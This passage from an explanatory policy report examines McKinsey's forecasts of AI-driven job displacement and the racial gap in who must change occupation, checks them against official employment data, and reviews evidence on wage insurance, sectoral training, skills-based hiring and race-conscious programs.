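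This reversal affects the racial gap because the share of Black workers in transportation and material moving is 4.7 points higher than the share of White workers. If McKinsey raised its estimate of displacement in that field by 15 points, the gap would widen by about 0.7 points (4.7 × 0.15), as much as the whole gap in 2019. The reversal may therefore explain part of the increase from 10% to 20%.

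### Have the occupations shrunk as projected?

Official employment figures allow a partial test of these projections. The table compares McKinsey's July 2023 projections, divided by eight to give a yearly average, with the latest annual change. The figures for salespeople and health aides come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) and the bureau's figures for the year before. The Daily Herald, a newspaper, reported the change for secretaries from the same survey.

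| Occupation | Projected change, 2022–30 | Average per year | Actual change, May 2024 to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salespersons | −830,000 | −104,000 | About +100,000 |
| Administrative assistants | −710,000 | −89,000 | −31,000 (secretaries, except legal, medical and executive) |
| Health aides, technicians and wellness workers | +3,500,000 | +438,000 | About +300,000 (home health and personal care aides only) |

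Care work is growing roughly as McKinsey projected. Secretarial work is shrinking more slowly than projected, and retail sales jobs didn't shrink that year, though the published totals are too rounded to show whether they grew.

Customer service employment is declining faster than McKinsey expected. Ellingrud and colleagues projected a 13% fall in customer service and sales jobs over eight years, but the number of customer service representatives fell by 4.8% in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. The 2019 article's figures imply roughly 2.75 million representatives in 2017, and there were still about 2.7 million in May 2024. Most of the decline therefore seems to have come in a single year, well after ChatGPT's release. Black workers held 17% of these jobs in 2017.

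Retail salespersons have followed the opposite pattern. Their number fell from about 4.8 million in 2017, a figure implied by the 2019 article, to 3.9 million in May 2025, but much of the loss came during the pandemic. Ellingrud and colleagues estimate that 447,000 retail salespersons and 443,000 general office clerks left those occupations between 2019 and 2022, after allowing for retirements. They saw this as a sign that the changes McKinsey had forecast were arriving early.

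The pandemic makes it hard to establish whether automation reduced sales jobs. It closed shops and moved customers online, so salespeople could have lost their jobs without any automation. Transportation services grew over the same three years, despite McKinsey's warning about truck drivers.

The official survey is a limited test of McKinsey's projections. It pools three years of employers' responses, so it can be slow to show sudden changes. The government has also merged some occupations McKinsey named in 2019, such as fast-food workers and counter attendants. And employment totals can't test the 2019 displacement rates, because an occupation can lose a third of its old work to machines and still grow.

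One assumption has already failed. Ellingrud and colleagues assumed that the United States would keep moving toward net-zero emissions, which they expected to create a net gain of about 700,000 jobs. The federal government has since left the Paris climate agreement and cut support for clean energy.

Researchers will be able to test the racial ratio only after 2030, by applying the actual change in each occupation to the jobs that each group held in 2022 and checking whether the result is close to 1.1. A slow start wouldn't disprove the projection, since companies often adopt a technology slowly at first and faster later. The forecast for gateway jobs runs until 2060.

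### What do critics say about such forecasts?

The best-known dispute is over Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. UCLA used their risk scores for its estimates of Latino workers' jobs. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different tasks, many of them hard to automate. Using survey data on individual workers' tasks, they put the figure at 9%. Frey and Osborne replied that they had estimated what technology could do, not how many jobs would disappear.

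By analyzing activities, McKinsey avoids part of this problem, but it still gives every worker in an occupation the same risk.

In 2022 another critic, Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared forecasts with what had happened in occupations that writers on automation often described as threatened. He found little sign that technology was destroying jobs faster than before. His finding is evidence against the forecasts of the 2010s, including McKinsey's 2019 article, but his study predates ChatGPT and can't settle how generative AI will affect jobs.

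McKinsey's results also look more precise than they are. Its 2023 estimate that technology could take over 29.5% of hours by 2030 is the midpoint of a range from 3.7% to 55.3%. McKinsey attached no probability to that range, so it is not a confidence interval. Yet Ellingrud and colleagues gave a single figure for how many people would need a new occupation. The 2019 article gave no range for its displacement rates, although the gap between Black and White workers was less than one percentage point. Neither Gioino nor EconoTimes reports a range around the 20% in the 2026 finding.

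Chui (2023), who worked on the July 2023 report, wrote that its researchers "do not pretend to be able to predict the future". The report calls its analysis a long-term view of how the labor market could change, not a short-term forecast. This is a reasonable defense of building scenarios, but readers still need to know how much the racial gap varies between them.

Outsiders can't trace why the outlook for transportation changed, because McKinsey doesn't publish enough of its judgments. In 2023 its researchers matched 2,100 work activities to 18 capabilities, such as understanding language, and estimated when technology would have those capabilities and cost less than paying people. McKinsey explains these steps in the report but doesn't list the scores for each occupation, and it describes the data set in the 2019 article as "proprietary".

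McKinsey's commercial interest could lead it to overstate job losses or, because it sells advice on adopting AI, to play them down. The 2019 article used the McKinsey Global Institute's data but came from McKinsey's Public Sector Practice, a consulting group, so the institute's assurances about its funding may not apply to the article. Both the article and the July 2023 report recommend retraining, cite the training nonprofit Generation as an example, and disclose that McKinsey helped found it.

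Some critics accept McKinsey's warnings but not its optimism. The December 2023 article argued that generative AI could help close the racial gap if companies used it with fairness in mind. Amy Slaton, a historian at Drexel University, told the Center for Public Integrity that the systems in which people of color live and work seldom change. Jan Shelly Brown, the article's lead author, told Fortune that a wider gap wasn't inevitable, but that business leaders would have to intervene to prevent it. Slaton and Brown differ mainly over how likely such change is.

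Terrence Cummings of Guild, a company that runs education programs for employers, told Work Shift that AI would change jobs sooner than McKinsey's period of 2030 to 2060 suggested. McKinsey has since forecast faster automation.

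## What could narrow the gap?

Employers and governments could change which work disappears or help people who lose work move into good jobs. Most of the well-tested measures do the latter, so they would not lower McKinsey's 20% figure, which counts how many people need a new occupation regardless of how they fare afterwards. The best evidence is for training aimed at jobs in a particular industry. Dropping degree requirements, one of McKinsey's main ideas, has so far rarely changed who gets hired.

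### What does McKinsey propose?

In its November report, McKinsey identifies risks that could widen the racial gaps, Gioino writes. A month earlier, Kutcher and Catlin proposed remedies for the whole workforce, many of them involving credentials.

Kutcher and Catlin start with employers, who will find workers scarcer as the population ages. A company may lay off administrative staff in one division while advertising for project coordinators in another. They argue that the company would spend less by training its own staff through apprenticeships than by hiring outsiders who already have the credentials. They also want employers to stop requiring degrees where the law doesn't, and to test applicants' skills directly.

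Under proposals to narrow the gap, states would cut back licensing rules and make credentials "stackable", so that short qualifications add up to longer ones. A home health aide's first course might then count toward a nursing assistant credential. Colleges would design courses around what growing occupations require and publish what their graduates earn. Governments would subsidize education and offer tax incentives for retraining.

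Of these ideas, apprenticeships would remove the most obstacles at once, because an apprentice earns a wage while learning and already has an employer.

### Could employers displace less of the work?

An estimated 40% of Black workers' automated hours would be displaced, compared with 37% for White workers. To close that gap, employers would have to augment about one in 13 of the Black workers' hours they would otherwise displace. For Latino workers, they would have to augment about one in 10.

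In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that government can push employers in this direction through its purchasing, taxes and research funding. Their tax argument builds on *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, a 2020 paper by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, which estimated that the United States taxed labor at more than 25% and equipment and software at around 5%. Because of that gap, a warehouse may replace its packers with a robot that would save it no money if the tax rates were equal.

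However, equal rates would discourage automation in general, including the kind that supports workers. Nobody has shown that equal rates would help packers more than accountants, so their effect on the racial gap is unknown.

Unions can also bargain over automation, but fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to one, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). Mail sorters are an exception. The American Postal Workers Union's contract has long protected career employees with enough years of service from layoffs, so the Postal Service has mostly cut these jobs by not replacing people who leave. The contract doesn't help younger Black workers who would once have been hired for them.

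### Can workers afford to retrain?

Some workers can't train full time because they would lose several months' wages. Unemployment insurance, which temporarily replaces part of a laid-off worker's pay, generally isn't available to someone who quits a job in a shrinking occupation to retrain. The research organization Equitable Growth warns in *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* that the current rules also exclude millions of workers whom AI may affect.

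Black workers are less likely to get unemployment insurance even when they qualify. *Racial Inequality in Unemployment Insurance Receipt and Take-Up* (2021), by Elira Kuka and Bryan Stuart, found that Black people who left or lost a job were 24% less likely than White people to receive it, mainly because eligible Black workers were less likely to claim it. Making benefits easier to claim would therefore narrow this gap without any rule that mentions race.

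Paying people to retrain would be expensive but not impossible. Replacing half the wages of a worker on $38,000 a year for six months would cost $9,500. Doing this for all 1.1 million people who need a new occupation each year would cost about $10.5 billion annually. In 2024 the federal government gave states about $2.9 billion for training and job services under its main workforce law.

*Wage insurance* pays people who have already found a new job at lower pay. The federal government offered it under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. Workers aged 50 or over who took a new job paying up to $50,000 received half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Under those rules, a mail sorter whose pay fell from $57,000 to $45,000 would receive $6,000 a year and reach the limit after 20 months.

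Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied this program in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) by comparing people just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned about $18,000 more in total over the next four years. The researchers estimate that the government recovered the cost through higher taxes and lower spending on other benefits.

An earlier trial in Canada was less encouraging. Researchers offered randomly chosen displaced workers a supplement worth 75% of any loss in pay, and it had little effect on how quickly they found work. The American results also may not apply to younger workers, because they come from people around 50 who had lost their jobs to trade.

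Wage insurance would also do little for most of the people McKinsey is concerned about. A cashier's pay can seldom fall much further, so she would receive little or nothing. It would help mail sorters more because they have more pay to lose.

In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan describes a related kind of insurance for workers whose jobs AI disrupts and estimates its cost. Brookings reports that Anthropic also proposed a form of wage insurance in June.

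### Does training lead to a better job?

Whether training helps depends on the kind. *Sectoral* programs prepare people for specific jobs in an industry that is hiring, and usually add coaching and help from staff who know the employers. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of such programs for low-wage workers. Earnings rose by 12% to 34% after training, mostly because people got better-paid jobs rather than because more people had work.

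Many participants in these trials were Black or Latino:

- Year Up gives people aged 18 to 24 about six months of training and a six-month internship, with a stipend. A federal trial randomly assigned 2,544 applicants, most of them Black or Latino. They earned less than the control group during the program, but about $7,000 to $8,000 a year more afterwards, and the gain lasted for at least seven years.
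- Project QUEST in San Antonio helps adults through community college courses, mainly in health care. About three-quarters of the 410 people in its trial were Latino, and most were women. Nine years on, those offered a place earned about $5,000 a year more than the control group.

Project QUEST is especially relevant because McKinsey expects much of the growth in demand to be in health care. Year Up's results are less certain to hold, because its trial began a decade before ChatGPT and it trained many participants for office and computer support jobs that AI may now affect.

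These programs also turn away many applicants, often because of weak reading or math or because the applicant seems unlikely to finish, so the gains don't show what would happen if everyone who needed a new occupation enrolled. Year Up cost about $28,000 per person, although employers paid more than half of that through the internships. At that price, training 1.1 million people would cost about $31 billion a year.

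Ordinary federal training has a weaker record. The Labor Department paid for a trial that randomly assigned about 35,000 job seekers in 28 areas to different levels of service. One-on-one help from staff raised earnings, but adding access to money for training did not raise them further in the first 30 months. Participants often chose their own courses, whereas sectoral programs choose occupations with vacancies.

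Brookings blames the US training system, as well as the courses themselves, for poor results. The United States spends a small share of its GDP on training, directs most of its subsidies to college for young people, and seldom ties funding to results. Former labor secretary Tom Perez called this approach "train and pray".

Evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance have reached different conclusions about whether its training raises earnings. In a 2012 study for the Labor Department, researchers matched participants with similar unemployed workers and found that the participants earned less four years later. But workers with the worst prospects may be the ones who enroll in retraining, and matching can't fully correct for that. Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) addressed this problem by comparing similar workers who got different decisions partly by chance, because some government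 investigators approved more applications than others. He found that approval raised earnings by a total of about $50,000 over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end.

His result is the more credible of the two. It suggests that retraining can help people who lose their jobs mid-career, but that one course may not be enough for a decade of change.

### Does dropping a degree requirement change who is hired?

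Dropping degree requirements usually does little to increase the hiring of workers without degrees. In *Skills-Based Hiring* (2024), Matt Sigelman, Joseph Fuller and Alex Martin compared job advertisements with the career histories of the people large companies then hired. The number of roles for which employers dropped a degree requirement almost quadrupled between 2014 and 2023. For those roles, the share of new hires without a degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points.

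Researchers estimate that dropping degree requirements opened jobs to about 97,000 extra workers a year, out of 77 million hires. Nearly half of the companies that dropped them hired much the same people as before. But a little over a third increased their hiring of people without degrees by almost a fifth, which suggests that the policy works when managers also change how they choose between applicants. An administrative assistant without a degree who wants to be a project manager is no better off if the job advertisement stops asking for a degree but the manager still prefers applicants who have one.

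Hiring more people without degrees may not change the racial gap, because most White workers don't have a degree either. Employers who can no longer see one piece of information about applicants may also rely more on another. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Among employers that had previously asked, White applicants' lead over Black applicants in callbacks grew from 7% to 43%. Managers seem to have assumed that Black applicants were more likely to have a record.

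Replacing the degree requirement with a skills test avoids that problem, since employers still learn something about each applicant. David Autor and David Scarborough studied a retailer with 1,363 stores that replaced informal screening with a computerized personality test. Black applicants scored lower on average, but their share of new hires did not change, and the people hired stayed longer.

Removing licensing rules could also have mixed results. A license keeps out people who can't afford the training, but it also gives employers proof of ability. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung found in *Job Market Signaling through Occupational Licensing* that pay gaps between White men and Black workers were smaller among licensed workers than among unlicensed ones. States that follow McKinsey's advice would do better to trim needless coursework than to abolish every license.

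### Should help be broad or targeted, and should it start now?

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace and scale of AI job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers today. A second Equitable Growth paper (2026) gives a political reason to act quickly, citing research that links weak responses to earlier economic disruption with the rise of right-wing populism.

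Two Brookings publications recommend different mixes of policy. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favors targeted policies that can change as evidence arrives, and opposes sweeping intervention because the effects of AI will be uneven. *Getting to all-of-the-above* also expects uneven effects but calls for a wider range of action. It sorts policies into four types:

| Type | Purpose | Examples |
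|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the automation of jobs | Laws requiring a person to make certain decisions |
| Steers | Influence employers' and workers' choices | Tax changes, recruitment into nursing and trades |
| Buffers | Reduce the harm of losing work | Unemployment benefits, wage insurance, retraining |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work | A shorter week, public shares in AI wealth |

Critics of targeted aid doubt that anyone can choose the right workers to help. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the hypothetical example of Congress subsidizing radiologists who turn out not to need it, and argues for programs that respond to any economic shock instead. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason.

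McKinsey's changing forecasts for transportation support that criticism. A retraining program based on its 2019 warning about truck drivers would have spent years moving people out of jobs that were growing.

Unemployment insurance doesn't depend on such a forecast, because it pays only after someone loses a job. But it doesn't cover young people whom employers never hire, and the payroll data show the clearest sign of an AI effect in young people's hiring. Benefits alone also don't lead to a new career, and Equitable Growth recommends combining them with help finding work.

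Training has to be more selective, since a college must decide whether to teach nursing or bookkeeping. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends frequently collecting data on AI use and on workers' moves between jobs, and preparing programs that can respond quickly. This would let governments strengthen general benefits now and choose training courses later, with better information.

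The Joint Center argues for targeting the Black rural South, where it says displaced workers could find it much harder to get another job because there may be fewer openings. In its November 2026 report, it urges local governments to limit the harm from data centers and expand retraining, and suggests agreements between residents and the companies that build there. Retraining can't do much in a county with no vacancies, so such agreements would need to include jobs as well as retraining.

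### Should programs take race into account?

The main argument for taking race into account in training programs is that equal training doesn't guarantee equal results. Employers may still discriminate, and in the public programs that the Philadelphia Fed examined, White participants chose training that led to better pay. Staff may never notice such a difference if their program doesn't look at race. Black and Latino households also have less wealth to live on during training.

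The main practical argument against using race to decide who qualifies is that race poorly predicts who needs help. The table uses the earlier estimates for McKinsey's base case.

| Who could enroll | Workers eligible | Of these, workers who need a new occupation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 157 million | 11 million | 7% |
| Black and Latino workers | 49 million | 3.9 million | 8% |
| Workers in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs | 63 million | 7.7 million | 12% |

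A program only for Black and Latino workers would leave out about 7 million people who need a new occupation. A program for low-paid workers would reach twice as many affected people as that program, including most of the affected Black and Latino workers.

Help offered to workers of all races can also narrow the racial gap. By the earlier estimates, 68 in every 1,000 Black or Latino workers and 57 in every 1,000 White workers will have to change occupation without a direct pathway. If a program gave half of each group a good route, 34 Black or Latino workers and about 28 White workers per 1,000 would still lack one. The gap would fall from 11 per 1,000 to between 5 and 6, although Black and Latino workers would still be about 20% more likely to lack a route.

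Targeting occupations instead of races has a historical precedent. In 1966 Congress extended the federal minimum wage to farms, restaurants, nursing homes and other services, which together employed nearly a third of Black workers. The law didn't mention race, but in *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality* (2021), Ellora Derenoncourt and Claire Montialoux estimated that the extension accounted for more than 20% of the fall in the earnings gap between Black and White workers in the following years. A program for hand packers, cashiers and mail sorters could have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

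The law now favors this approach. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in employment, including in apprenticeships and training. But in 1979, in *United Steelworkers v. Weber*, the Supreme Court allowed a Louisiana aluminum plant to reserve half the places in a training program for Black workers, who held under 2% of its skilled craft jobs. The Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions did not overrule that decision, but it encouraged challenges to other programs. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women.

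The Trump administration went further in January 2025, when an executive order required federal grant recipients to certify that they run no illegal diversity programs. A false certification can lead to heavy penalties. That July, the Justice Department warned in guidance that even a neutral criterion, such as location, may be unlawful if an organization chooses it because of the racial makeup of the people it would select. Guidance isn't law, though, and in 2023 an appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions rules even though officials had hoped they would increase diversity. A program for the rural South would be easier to defend if it were based on the region's unemployment and lack of job vacancies.

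Organizations can still recruit in places where many Black and Latino people live, as long as anyone eligible can enroll. *Some in NY fret about being hit by the AI bus* (Higgins, 2026) describes The Knowledge House, which teaches coding and design to underserved young people in the Bronx, and a beginners' AI course run by the Rev. Al Sharpton's organization. Demand for such courses may be strong. In a survey by the nonprofit JFF (2025), more than half of Black respondents used AI tools at least weekly, compared with about 40% of all respondents. Brookings considers AI literacy important but cautions that training alone doesn't create good jobs.

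McKinsey made a similar choice when it broadened its institute's remit, which it said was "not a shift away from Black economic mobility".

### What have governments enacted?

Federal policy has concentrated on training. In July 2025 Congress extended Pell Grants, the main federal aid for low-income students, to job courses lasting eight to 15 weeks. The change takes effect in July 2026. A course qualifies only if at least 70% of its students complete it and at least 70% find work. This ties money to results, as Brookings recommends. But the month of instruction a home health aide needs is too short to qualify, and the grants are too small to replace lost wages. In April 2025 President Trump also ordered agencies to plan for a million new apprentices a year.

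Other federal support has shrunk. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in July 2022, which closed the program and its wage insurance to new groups of workers. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to stop prioritizing cases about *disparate impact*, in which a rule that doesn't mention race excludes one group more than another without a good business reason. The Supreme Court had ruled such practices illegal in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about a company that required a high school diploma for jobs that didn't need one. Workers can still sue, but they get less government help in challenging the degree requirements that McKinsey wants employers to drop.

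A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make employers disclose layoffs caused by AI. Bills in New Jersey would give workers a right to retraining, and bills in New York would tax companies that replace workers or deny those companies subsidies. All of these were still proposals as of late June 2026. By then, New York's governor had set up a commission to recommend ways to protect workers.

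States have gone further in limiting AI directly. In 2025 Illinois banned using AI to replace community college teachers and mental health professionals. Several states have followed California in requiring human judgment in sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer should pay for treatment. More than 20 states have also dropped degree requirements for many state government jobs since Maryland did so in 2022. This could especially help Black workers, who are more likely than White workers to work for government.

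The AI limits already in force mostly protect professionals and the people who depend on them, and do little for cashiers or hand packers. Bills pending in several states in June would have protected other workers, including commercial truck drivers.
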